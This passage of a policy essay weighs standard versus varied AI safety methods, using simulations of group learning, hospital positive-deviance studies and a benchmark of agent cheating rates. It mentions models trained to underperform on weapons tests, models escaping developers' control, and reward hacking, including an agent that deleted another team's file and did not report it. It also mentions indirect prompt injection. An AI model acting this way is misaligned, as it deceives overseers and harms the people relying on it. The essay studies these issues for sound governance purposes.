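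The case for standardizing measurements but not methods depends on a clearer distinction between the two than exists. For example, a required test of biological danger influences which models get strong safeguards, so a flawed test could mislead every developer at once.

Developers can also train a model for a common test. A company that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on questions about weapons, and could teach the model to fail or refuse questions like the published ones while leaving related knowledge intact. Accidental leaks raise scores instead, because a model trained on the answers will seem more capable than it is. The Frontier Model Forum warns about both problems and suggests publishing some of a test's questions and keeping the rest hidden.

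The hidden questions can also expose cheating. Suppose a test has 200 questions of similar difficulty, half of them public, and a model answers 20% of the public half correctly and 55% of the hidden half. Its developer would need to explain the gap. This works only if someone other than the developer holds the hidden half and replaces questions as they leak.

Developers could also report results from the shared test alongside results from their own. The shared score would allow comparison, and the company's own test would provide an alternative if the shared one proved poor. Disagreements between the two would be especially useful for showing researchers what to investigate, such as when the shared test found little danger but a developer's expert panel found a lot. Running both tests would add work to every release, which would burden small companies most, and the arrangement fails if regulators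 act only on the shared score.

Expiry dates could keep rules from requiring tests that no longer work. The Oxford researchers note that ISO reviews its standards every five years. A developer that releases a model every three months would release about 20 in that time. A rule could instead make a required test lapse after 18 months unless an official body renews it, with published evidence that the scores still distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. OpenAI already suspects that two of its four biology question sets no longer make this distinction.

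Only the test should lapse, because if the duty to report lapsed too, neglect or lobbying could end disclosure altogether. Replacing a test also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, as Anthropic found when a new version of the virology questions reversed the order of two of its models. Running both versions for a few releases would show how much of a change in scores came from the test.

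### Paperwork in place of safety

A developer could file every document on time and still run a dangerous model with weak protections. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", whereas adequate regulation would require demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so it must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

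This is a serious objection to SB 53, since "trust but verify" needs someone to verify. According to another analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, once there were enough AI auditors. The final law left them out. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law creating state-approved verifiers. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no developer has to use one, though a court may consider an audit if someone later sues over harm.

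*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, written in February 2025, gives a reason to think documentation requirements are more useful than their critics expect. Companies with no duty to document dangers have an incentive not to, because an engineer's written warning can help the other side in a lawsuit, and lawyers advise their clients accordingly. Requiring companies to write risks down and show the documents to outsiders removes that option. *Pitfalls* also proposes letting courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers, so that a developer would have to explain why it hadn't taken a precaution that all its competitors took.

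That proposal would give comparable reports some force without requiring a particular safeguard. But it would also push developers toward whatever most of them already do, including their shared mistakes, and a developer trying something new and better might look negligent. A court would have to decide whether the unusual method worked as well as the common one, which again depends on a valid way to measure how well each works.

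### Evidence as a reason to wait

*Pitfalls* mainly warns against demanding proof before regulation. Opponents of tobacco and climate regulation asked for more research for decades, and the delay protected their industries. The paper distinguishes substantive rules, which restrict what companies may do (such as a ban on a food ingredient), from process rules, which make them document and disclose information (such as a nutrition label requirement). Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the evidence.

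The history is accurate, but it includes only cases in which the people asking for more evidence turned out to be wrong. Some rules are premature, and *Pitfalls* allows for that. It also too readily treats the burden of process rules as negligible. Registering a model takes an afternoon, but an independent assessment of its risks may take months and require scarce experts.

The warning also applies to the middle position. Free choice until a comparison shows a winner can become permanent, because a company that dislikes the result can always ask for another year of data, and comparing a handful of developers may never produce a clear winner. Legislators could guard against this by deciding in advance what will end the period of free choice. For example, they could have outside teams attack every developer's weapons filter for a year under the same conditions. If one type of filter clearly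 did best, developers using other types would have to match its performance by any method they liked. If none did, a modest minimum would take effect anyway.

California set no such condition, but events have since prompted it to act. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The bill would have required safety testing, yearly audits and the ability to shut models down. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that two years later, after models had escaped their developers' control, he ordered work on new rules that revived parts of the bill. It is unknown whether the bill would have prevented any of the escapes.

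The resulting recommendations go well beyond disclosure. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on November 18, the governor's office proposes that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI developers. The proposal would require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and would let officials order an emergency shutdown. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. The governor's office justifies the change by citing the escapes and companies' efforts to have AI build its own successors. Those are reasons to act soon, but they don't establish which safeguards the baseline should include.

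## Whether variation helps a group find better methods

Legislators who want to write safeguards into a baseline need good ones to choose from. Developers who each try something different may find better safeguards than developers who all follow one rule, or they may spread their effort over too many methods and improve none of them. Nobody has tested this with AI developers. Economists, philosophers and organization theorists have studied the general problem for decades, mostly with computer simulations and games played by small groups of volunteers. They describe it as a trade-off between exploration (trying things whose value is unknown) and exploitation (using what already works).

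### Learning from people who disagree with the rules

The simulation that most resembles an industry standard comes from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991). It has an organization with 50 members and a code, March's term for the beliefs and practices that the organization teaches to everyone. In the model, reality consists of 30 yes-or-no questions with randomly chosen answers. Each member starts with a randomly assigned yes, no or no opinion on each question, and the code starts with no opinions.

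In every round, a member switches to the code's answer with probability *p*₁ on each question where the code has a different answer. The code changes only in response to members who have more right answers than it does. If most of these members disagree with the code's answer to a question, the code switches with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ, where *k* is the number who disagree minus the number who agree. If *p*₂ is 0.5 and *k* is 3, that probability is 0.875. Eventually the members and the code agree on every answer, right or wrong, and nothing changes after that.

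March ran each version 80 times. On average, the organization ended up knowing more when its members conformed slowly, because the code could improve only by adopting views from members who disagreed with it. Suppose a member holds a correct but unpopular view and the code doesn't change. If *p*₁ is 0.9, the chance that the member still holds that view after three rounds is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If *p*₁ is 0.1, the chance is 0.9³, or 73%. The organization ended up knowing the most when members conformed slowly and the code changed quickly. Formal standards tend to do the opposite, since they change slowly and a law can require every company to comply by the same date.

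At any given average learning speed, a mixture of fast and slow learners ended up knowing more than a group whose members all learned at the same speed. But until the group settled, the slow learners supplied most of the new knowledge and the fast learners got most of the benefit, so members had no obvious reason to learn slowly. If AI developers are in the same position, leaving them free to differ may not produce enough variety. That would fit the fact that so many of their safety frameworks resemble Anthropic's.

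March then let reality change by giving each of the 30 answers a 2% chance of flipping each round, so about three changed every five rounds. With a fixed membership, the code improved for a while and then decayed until it was no better than guessing, because everyone had come to agree and nobody was left to correct it. When newcomers with random opinions replaced about a tenth of the members each round, the code stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, and helped only because some of them disagreed with the code and were right. March notes that recruits whose beliefs already matched the code would be much less useful. A licensing rule that made every new AI company adopt the official method before its first release could have the same drawback.

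Nobody in the model runs tests, so disagreement is the only source of new knowledge. A real developer that follows a standard can still discover by experiment that the standard is wrong. The model also leaves out the harm that wrong answers cause while the group is learning. March also assumes that the code can be updated to reflect the beliefs of members who are more accurate than it is, but in AI safety those members are hard to identify when harms are rare.

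### Giving up too soon

In the philosopher Kevin Zollman's simulations, people do run tests, but only on the method they think is better. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two try it. Each gets a discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

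By Bayes' rule, each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. If all four researchers hear both results, the most optimistic researcher's odds fall from 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94, to 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. Nobody then favors the new treatment, so nobody tests it again, and further work on the old treatment can't reveal the mistake. The chance of getting two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

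In 2007 Zollman simulated larger groups with different patterns of communication. In a ring, each researcher sees the results of two neighbors, while in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. He gave the researchers random initial beliefs and ran each pattern 10,000 times, stopping when everyone had abandoned the new method or was more than 99.99% sure it was better. The ring found the better method more often than the complete network but took much longer. He then tried every possible network of up to six people. Networks of six found the better method roughly 80% to 90% of the time, and those with fewer links generally did better. In a sparse network, a run of bad luck discourages only the few people who see it, and the others keep testing.

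Zollman's 2010 version of the model included researchers who were harder to persuade. Like limited communication, their stubbornness helped keep the group from abandoning the better method too early, but a group with both could stay divided indefinitely. Disagreement helped when it lasted long enough for evidence to accumulate and then ended.

### How hard the problem has to be

The two methods in Zollman's simulations are almost equally good, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the 2007 simulations with different numbers, at least 10,000 times for each setting. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method's success rate was 51%, and disappeared at 52.5%.

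Larger groups also gained less from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was right every time but took 1,977. The ring's advantage grew when each researcher ran fewer trials per round, because small samples are more often misleading. Limiting communication therefore helped only when a few researchers with little data were comparing methods of nearly equal quality.

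Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues see better remedies than keeping people uninformed. Researchers can keep testing both methods for a while, regardless of which looks better, or agree on how much data they need before they reject one. Everyone can then use all the evidence. In related simulations by Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld, researchers sometimes tried the method they thought was worse. When they did so often enough, the complete network did better than the ring.

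This criticism weakens the case for limited communication more than the case for varied methods, because developers can share all their results without all using the same method. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) separates sharing evidence from conforming, in a model where people feel pressure to act like their neighbors regardless of the evidence. Conforming can help a group when it is the only way to pass on what people know. When people can see one another's evidence and keep collecting more, that benefit tends to disappear.

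Conforming still makes some sense for AI developers because they publish their policies but keep many of their results private. A company that copies a rival's practice may be making reasonable use of the little information it has. Better reporting would give companies less reason to copy one another blindly.

### Problems with many possible answers

In Zollman's model, researchers choose between two methods, but a safety process has many interacting parts. Adopting a stricter filter or a new monitor alone might make a developer's process worse, even though adopting both would make it much better. Theorists describe this kind of problem as a rugged landscape, where each location is a combination of parts and its height is how well that combination works. A developer that changes one part at a time and keeps only the improvements will stop at the top of a nearby hill, which may not be the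 highest.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this kind of search in 2007. In each round, each agent copied a linked agent's solution if it was better than its own. Otherwise, it made a small change to its own solution and kept the change if it helped. Well-connected groups led at first because good solutions spread quickly through them. Poorly connected groups did better in the end because they had explored more solutions before everyone settled on the same one.

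Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, cites ten papers, including Lazer and Friedman's, for the benefits of a diverse search. He adds that the benefit depends on the problem being difficult. When each small improvement leads toward the best solution, people are likely to find it by themselves.

Copying can also help a group discard its worst methods but make its best ones worse. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) models a community of scientists who adopt theories that appear successful. When the scientists copied heavily, they pursued fewer kinds of theory. They became very good at discarding the worst theories, but the top quarter of the theories they produced got worse. A common safety standard might likewise improve the weakest developers' practices while making an outstanding method less likely to appear.

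March similarly argues that several independent projects will probably do worse on average than one coordinated project, but that their results will vary more, so the best of them may be exceptional. The best result is what matters when developers are looking for a method they can all adopt later, but the worst result matters more when they are guarding models already in public use, where one company's failure could harm everyone.

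### Experiments with people

Real people may not copy one another as mechanically as simulated agents do. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) reports an experiment in which volunteers guessed numbers and saw their neighbors' guesses and scores. Less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was harder, as the simulations predicted.

A larger 2012 study by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite. They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem. Well-connected groups did better than poorly connected ones, even though the researchers chose a problem with features that should have favored the poorly connected groups. Groups that shared information also did better than people working independently, because good solutions could spread.

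Mason and Watts explain the result by how individuals decided when to explore and when to copy, which both the network and the possible rewards influenced. If people adjust how much they explore based on what they see others doing, a simulation in which everyone copies by a fixed rule may overstate the danger of good communication. Zollman lists this study among the experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped, but its main result is evidence against the view that limiting information helps.

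*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 competitions in which data scientists, whose work is closer to that of AI developers, worked on difficult statistical modeling problems. Groups with less efficient communication consistently found better solutions. Participants adopted a new solution only if it was better than their current one, as Lazer and Friedman's agents did.

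Differences in how people copy may explain why the experiments disagree. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* describes a study in which well-connected groups did better when members adopted the solution they saw most often, while less connected groups did better when members copied the best performer. AI developers may be closer to copying a perceived leader, since many modeled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, but nobody has studied how they choose their tests or filters.

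Sharing evidence, for example through common reporting, may also reduce the variety of methods developers try. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave 16-person groups a complex problem and recorded both the facts they gathered and the theories they proposed. In densely clustered groups, where a person's contacts were mostly in contact with one another, people found more varied facts but proposed less varied theories. Close contact among developers might similarly help them discover more about their models' dangers but lead them to think alike about what to do.

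### Six developers and one new method

Suppose an established way of finding dangerous behavior succeeds in 50% of trials. A new way succeeds in 60%, but nobody knows this yet, and developers will drop it if it succeeds in fewer than half of their trials. A developer that tries it five times has a 32% chance of seeing two successes or fewer and dropping it. If the whole industry follows that developer's decision, it loses a better method about a third of the time.

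Suppose six developers each run five trials and decide for themselves. The chance that all six drop the new method is 0.32⁶, or about 0.001. If they instead pooled their 30 trials and decided together, the new method would score below half about 10% of the time. The last row of the table shows what happens if the new method is worse than the old one.

| | **One developer decides for all** | **Six decide separately** | **Six pool their trials** |
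|---|---|---|---|
| **Total trials** | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| **Chance that everyone drops the better method** | 32% | 0.1% | 10% |
| **Average success rate across developers afterward** | 56.8% | 56.8% | 59.0% |
| **Chance that at least one developer keeps the new method if it succeeds only 40% of the time** | 32% | 90% | 18% |

When six developers decide separately, at least one will almost certainly keep the better method, but on average about two will go back to the worse one. Right after the trials, the industry's expected success rate is no higher than if one developer had decided for everyone. It improves later only if someone compares the six developers' records and those using the worse method switch. Separate testing is also bad at getting rid of poor methods. If the new method is worse than the old one, there is a 90% chance that at least one developer will keep it.

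Pooling gives the best average, but when the pooled result is misleading, all six developers make the same mistake and stop collecting the data that could correct it. They could reduce this risk by agreeing not to drop the method before 60 trials, which would lower the chance of a score below half to under 5%. They could also share every result while one or two of them kept using the new method regardless of its early score.

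Zollman describes exploration as a kind of public good, because the person who tries a doubtful option takes the risk and the whole group learns from the result. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) models people who decide how much to experiment, knowing that they will also learn from their neighbors' successes. As people gain more connections, they experiment less, and the group as a whole learns less. But they also benefit from others' discoveries, so they are best off with a moderate number of connections. A law requiring AI developers to publish their results could therefore lead them to run fewer tests, unless it also required a certain amount of testing.

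### When the same flaw is everywhere

Separate tests protect the industry only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of six developers has a test with a 10% chance of missing a particular danger. If the misses are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and any developer that finds it can warn the others. If all six use the same test in the same way, the chance is 10%.

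Sharing even part of a test removes most of the benefit. Let *p* be the chance that a test misses the danger, and let *β* be the fraction of misses caused by something all the tests share, such as a faulty set of questions. The chance that *n* tests all miss the danger is then about *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1, *β* at 0.2 and six tests, this is 0.02 plus less than one in a million. That is about 20,000 times the chance for fully independent tests, even though four-fifths of the misses still have separate causes. Adding more developers wouldn't help much, because the *βp* term doesn't depend on *n*.

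Anthropic and OpenAI both already use SecureBio's virology questions, so an error in them could mislead both companies. Anthropic's expert panels and OpenAI's laboratory question sets are more likely to fail for different reasons, which is a reason to keep using both, even if a study eventually finds one slightly better.

The arithmetic is different for filters against misuse, because an attacker needs only one hole. Suppose each of six companies' filters has a 10% chance of containing a serious hole. If the holes are independent, the chance that at least one filter has a serious hole is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If all six companies use the same filter, the chance is 10%. The shared filter therefore protects the public better, although its failure would expose every company's model at once.

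### Whether AI safety meets the conditions

The models and experiments suggest that variation helps when a problem is hard, evidence is scarce, people can see one another's results and failures are tolerable. Much of AI safety is hard enough, including the choice between expert panels and question sets for assessing biological danger. Other parts, such as agreeing on how to count refusals, are fairly easy, and developers learn little from doing them differently.

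Evidence about some safety practices is scarce because only a few companies train frontier models and laboratory trials with novices are slow. Rosenstock and colleagues still found an advantage for less connected groups in roughly these conditions. Filters are easier to study because an automated system can attack one thousands of times. With that much data, developers could probably identify any large difference between filters quickly, and they would gain little by keeping the weaker ones in use.

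AI developers see much less of one another's safety results than researchers do even in Zollman's ring, where each researcher sees two neighbors' data in full. Developers therefore have most of the disadvantages of variety and few of its benefits. Common reporting would help, even if it somewhat reduced the variety of methods.

The simulations provide little evidence about failures too severe to tolerate, because in most of them a bad choice means a poor result in one round and the group carries on. A developer that tries a weak test alongside a sound one loses only money and staff time, but trying a weak filter on a model capable of helping with a biological weapon could cause deaths that no later improvement would make up for. Developers can therefore safely vary their tests much more than the safeguards on their most dangerous released models. They can still compare unusual safeguards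 in simulated attacks before release.

An experiment could settle part of the dispute. The organizers could train models to have hidden dangerous behaviors, known only to them, and recruit teams of safety testers to find them. They would put the teams in groups of six and randomly assign each group to one of two rules. Under the uniform rule, all six teams would have to adopt whichever method had found the most behaviors in the previous round. Under the free rule, the teams would see the same results but choose their own methods. Running sixteen groups, as many as the competitions Brackbill and Centola ran, would require 96 teams, which would be expensive but feasible.

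The organizers would then count how many behaviors each group had found and how many its weakest team had missed. If the uniform groups kept up even after the easy behaviors were gone, the case for letting methods differ would be much weaker. If they fell behind, legislators could use the gap to estimate roughly how much discovery they would give up by requiring one method. Planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, so a win for the uniform groups would be more convincing if it also held for accidental ones.

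## Whether the best performers can be identified and copied

The organizers of that experiment would know how well each team had done because they would have planted the dangerous behaviors themselves. Outside an experiment, someone has to work out which developer is doing best before the others can copy it. Positive deviance, the method of spreading what unusually good performers do differently, starts with this step. Investigators look for good performers with similar resources to their peers, so that the peers can realistically copy them. If the method works for AI developers, letting their practices differ for a while could lead to a well-founded standard.

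### From Vietnamese villages to American hospitals

*The positive deviance approach* (Baxter and Lawton, 2022) traces the idea to international public health in the 1960s. Its best-known use came in the 1990s in rural Vietnam, where many young children were malnourished. Researchers looked in the same villages for mothers whose children were thriving. These mothers were cooking with tiny shrimps and crabs from the rice paddies. The food was plentiful, but most villagers thought it unsuitable for small children.

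The program spread the practice through 12-day sessions in people's homes. Mothers whose own children were thriving cooked rich meals for malnourished children and taught the other mothers about nutrition, according to *Leveraging the Positive Deviance Approach to Drive Behavior Change in Noncommunicable Diseases*, a 2026 review. The review reports that malnutrition fell by 85% during a two-year pilot, while Bradley, Curry and colleagues (2009), in *Research in action*, put the fall at 75%. Both are before-and-after figures, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the program, and Vietnamese incomes were rising quickly at the time.

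A later randomized trial is better evidence. Bradley and colleagues report that it found significant improvements in the health of children fed this way. Rising incomes would have helped both groups in the trial, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. But the program combined the shrimps and crabs with extra meals and lessons, which might have helped even without those foods. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for the program than for the researchers' explanation of why some children had been thriving.

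Bradley and colleagues adapted the method for hospitals as a four-stage process. First, researchers use reliable data to find hospitals that consistently do very well. They then visit those hospitals and interview the staff to form hypotheses about why they do well. Next, they test the hypotheses statistically in a larger, representative sample, which should rule out habits that the top hospitals merely happen to share. Finally, they work with professional bodies and likely adopters to spread the practices that the tests support.

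The method needs a performance measure that most people in the field accept, organizations that differ on that measure, and enough of them for the statistical test. Bradley and colleagues add that the method is unlikely to work where organizations guard their practices as trade secrets. Vietnamese villages met these conditions easily, since anyone could weigh a child and mothers had no commercial reason to hide what they fed their children.

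### The heart-attack case

In one severe kind of heart attack, a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart, and doctors can reopen the artery by threading a small balloon into it. Hospitals call the time between a patient's arrival and this treatment the door-to-balloon time. American guidelines set a target of 90 minutes, but in 2004 and 2005 fewer than half of patients were treated that quickly, and that share had barely changed for several years.

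Bradley and colleagues ranked hospitals in a national registry and found about 35 with a median time of 90 minutes or less over their last 50 cases. They first visited those that had improved most in the previous four years and stopped after 11, when visits were no longer producing new ideas. They interviewed 122 people, including cardiologists, nurses, ambulance crews and administrators.

They then surveyed a random sample of 365 hospitals and compared the answers with each hospital's treatment times. Five practices had a statistically significant link to speed.

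| **Practice** | **Minutes saved** |
|---|---|
| Staff expected to reach the treatment room within 20 to 30 minutes of a page, rather than longer | 16 |
| Hospital calls in the team while the patient is still in the ambulance, based on a heart tracing taken on the way | 15 |
| One phone call summons the whole team | 14 |
| Staff get immediate feedback on their times | 9 |
| Emergency doctors call in the team without waiting for a cardiologist | 8 |

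These are correlations, and a hospital that gives its staff quick feedback may also be better run in other ways. But most of these practices would save time in obvious ways, such as by replacing several phone calls with one, which makes a causal link more believable.

The American College of Cardiology and its partners then ran a national campaign, the D2B Alliance, with the support of 38 associations and agencies. It offered hospitals a toolkit, workshops and an online community, and asked chief executives to commit to the goal. About 1,000 of the 1,400 hospitals that performed the procedure joined. By 2008 about 75% of patients were treated within 90 minutes, the campaign's target.

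The improvement can't all be credited to the campaign. In the same period, Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, started to publish hospitals' results and pay modest rewards for meeting targets. Doctors could also count their work on the campaign toward renewing their certification. Patients at hospitals that had joined were more likely to get treatment on time than patients elsewhere, but the hospitals had chosen to join, and the most motivated ones might have improved anyway. Something in those three years clearly worked after years without progress, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the campaign.

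### Faster treatment, similar mortality

Faster treatment was supposed to save lives. In *Door-to-Balloon Time and Mortality among Patients Undergoing Primary PCI*, Menees, Peterson and colleagues (2013) studied nearly 97,000 admissions. They found that the national median time to treatment fell from 83 minutes in 2005 to 67 in 2009, and the share of patients treated within 90 minutes rose from 60% to 83%. But deaths in hospital did not fall with treatment time, and adjusted mortality stayed between 4.7% and 5.0%. They concluded that hospitals needed additional strategies to reduce mortality.

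The study covered roughly 24,000 patients a year, so a fall in mortality from 5.0% to 4.4% would probably have shown up.

Nallamothu, Normand and colleagues, including Bradley, replied in *Relation Between Door-to-Balloon Times and Mortality After Primary Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (2015). They proposed that hospitals had begun treating a different mix of patients, whose higher risk of death hid the benefit of speed. In their view, the flat national figures shouldn't be read as evidence about whether faster treatment helps an individual patient.

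An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that in the first year, 900 of every 1,000 patients are at low risk and 4% of them die, while 100 are at high risk and 14% of them die, for a total of 50 deaths. Faster treatment then cuts both death rates by a tenth, to 3.6% and 12.6%, but hospitals also start treating sicker people, so 150 of every 1,000 patients are now at high risk. The total barely changes, from 50 deaths per 1,000 patients to 49.5, although both groups are safer.

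Another national registry, with 70,093 patients admitted between 2006 and 2013, shows a similar pattern. *Annual Trends in Total Ischemic Time and One-Year Fatalities* reports that the typical time from first symptoms to treatment fell from 268 minutes to 230, while one-year mortality rose from 7.1% to 10.8% and patients' risk profile worsened. After adjusting for year of admission, patients who waited longer were still more likely to die.

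A weakness of the reply is that it depends on the newer patients having been sicker in ways the records missed, because Menees's mortality figures were flat even after adjustment for patients' recorded risks. *The Irreversible March of Time*, a 2025 review, gives a simpler explanation, which is that the wait in hospital is only part of the total delay. The 16 minutes that American hospitals saved would be about 6% of a 268-minute delay, so perhaps nobody should have expected a large effect on mortality.

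Speed probably does help individual patients, but the investigators chose hospitals for being fast, so they learned how to be fast. Studying the AI developer with the best score on a test would likewise show how to score well on that test, but not whether the developer's practices also reduced harm.

### How often anyone completes the method

The heart-attack project is unusual in having gone through all four stages. Baxter, Taylor and colleagues searched for uses of the method in health care published up to September 2014 and found 37 articles on 22 projects (*What methods are used to apply positive deviance within healthcare organisations?*, 2015). Most of the articles identified good performers or suggested why they did well. Only six tested the suggestions, three of them only at the original site. Six reported spreading the results. No article covered all four stages.

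The work was also of low quality. The articles scored an average of 23.3% on a standard checklist, and the best scored 50%. Some researchers picked their top performers from lists of award winners, and one study classed 40% of its sample as exceptional. Seven of the 22 projects looked only at top performers. This is a serious flaw, because a practice found at every excellent hospital, such as a morning safety meeting, may be just as common at mediocre ones.

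Baxter and colleagues also write that the heart-attack campaign increased patients' survival, although Menees's contrary result had appeared two years earlier. Even specialists who are criticizing their field for weak evidence can repeat a good story about top performers after contrary evidence has appeared.

Later work hasn't entirely fixed this. *Implementing behavior change in healthcare epidemiology and antimicrobial stewardship* describes a review of positive deviance in infection control that found 14 studies, eight of which reported better hand hygiene. None of the 14 was a randomized trial.

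### Luck at the top of a ranking

The top performers in a ranking owe their position partly to luck. Suppose six AI developers are equally safe, and each can expect 10 serious incidents a year. If the incidents are independent, the yearly counts will have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. On average, the lowest of the six counts will be about 6 and the highest about 14. An observer would see one developer with fewer than half as many incidents as another, and might reasonably decide to study the one with fewer, even though the difference is due to chance.

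The next year, each developer can again expect 10 incidents. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It can make a useless practice look effective. If the developer with 14 incidents copies a practice from the one with 6, its count will probably fall to around 10 even if the practice does nothing.

Longer records help. Over four years, each developer would be expected to have 40 incidents, and the lowest and highest totals would be about 32 and 48, or 8 and 12 a year. But AI developers change so quickly that a company's practices at the end of the four years might have little in common with those at the beginning.

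Luck was less of a problem for the hospital researchers because they had a time for every patient, so 50 cases per hospital were enough to rank hospitals reliably by speed. The same 50 cases would have been nearly useless for ranking hospitals by survival, which was what patients cared about. If 5% of patients die at every hospital, the chance of no deaths in 50 cases is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so roughly one hospital in 13 would have a perfect record by luck.

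### How many observations a comparison needs

Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of observations needed to tell two rates apart. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each developer needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

observations. If one developer's models misbehave in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and another's in 2 of every 1,000, the top of the fraction is 0.002995 and the bottom is 0.000001. The answer is about 23,500 tasks for each developer, in which one would have about 24 incidents and the other about 47. If the rates are 1 and 2 in a million, each developer needs about 23.5 million tasks.

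These numbers are less discouraging for AI than for surgery. A popular model handles 23,500 tasks very quickly, so developers have plenty of data on common misbehavior. But no amount of ordinary use will show how developers rank at preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

More data also can't correct for differences in how well developers detect incidents. Suppose two developers' models both misbehave in 2 of every 1,000 tasks, but one developer's monitor catches every case and the other's catches half. The developer with the worse monitor will seem twice as safe, and with a sample of 23,500 tasks from each, the difference will probably be statistically significant. An investigator who wanted to learn from the seemingly safer developer would then study the one that missed half its incidents.

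Public collections of incidents are also hard to use for ranking developers. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified user reports of AI agents misbehaving. A model with ten times as many users will get about ten times as many reports even if it behaves no worse, so ranking developers from these reports would require usage figures for each model. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws 18 of its cases from capability tests but leaves out some of the cheating that those tests found. It is useful for learning what agents do wrong, but not how often.

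### Cheating rates in the Gray Swan tests

A test that gives every model the same tasks avoids several of these problems. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent meets a task's scoring criteria through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose, or does something it shouldn't to finish the task. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

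The benchmark covers 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| **Developer** | **Model** | **Share of runs with cheating** |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| **Anthropic** | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
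| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| **Google DeepMind** | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| **xAI** | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be luck, so Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash do behave differently on these tasks. About ten independent runs of each model would usually be enough to detect a difference that size.

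Smaller gaps are much less certain. Reliably telling 0.8% from 4.1% would take about 340 independent runs of each model. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats aren't independent, because a model that cheats once on a task is likely to cheat on it again. A model could score 0.8% by cheating in one of five runs on a single scenario and never on the other 24. Faisal reports that the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly reaching Astra's score at the low end and Gemini 4 Neon's at the high end.

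Which developer performs best also depends on the danger. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An investigator might start with Google to learn about resisting such attacks, but would start with OpenAI to learn about honest work.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in staying on good terms with some of the companies it ranks. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also publishes its data, so outsiders can check its rankings, which they can't do with most developers' own results.

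### Why the ranking doesn't reveal the cause

The tracker could serve as the first stage of a positive deviance study, the search for top performers, but it gives little evidence of why they did well. Astra may cheat less because OpenAI rewarded different behavior in training, because OpenAI caught more cheating during training, or because the model is capable enough to do most of the tasks honestly. If capability is the reason, a developer with a less capable model could copy all of OpenAI's safety practices without reducing cheating.

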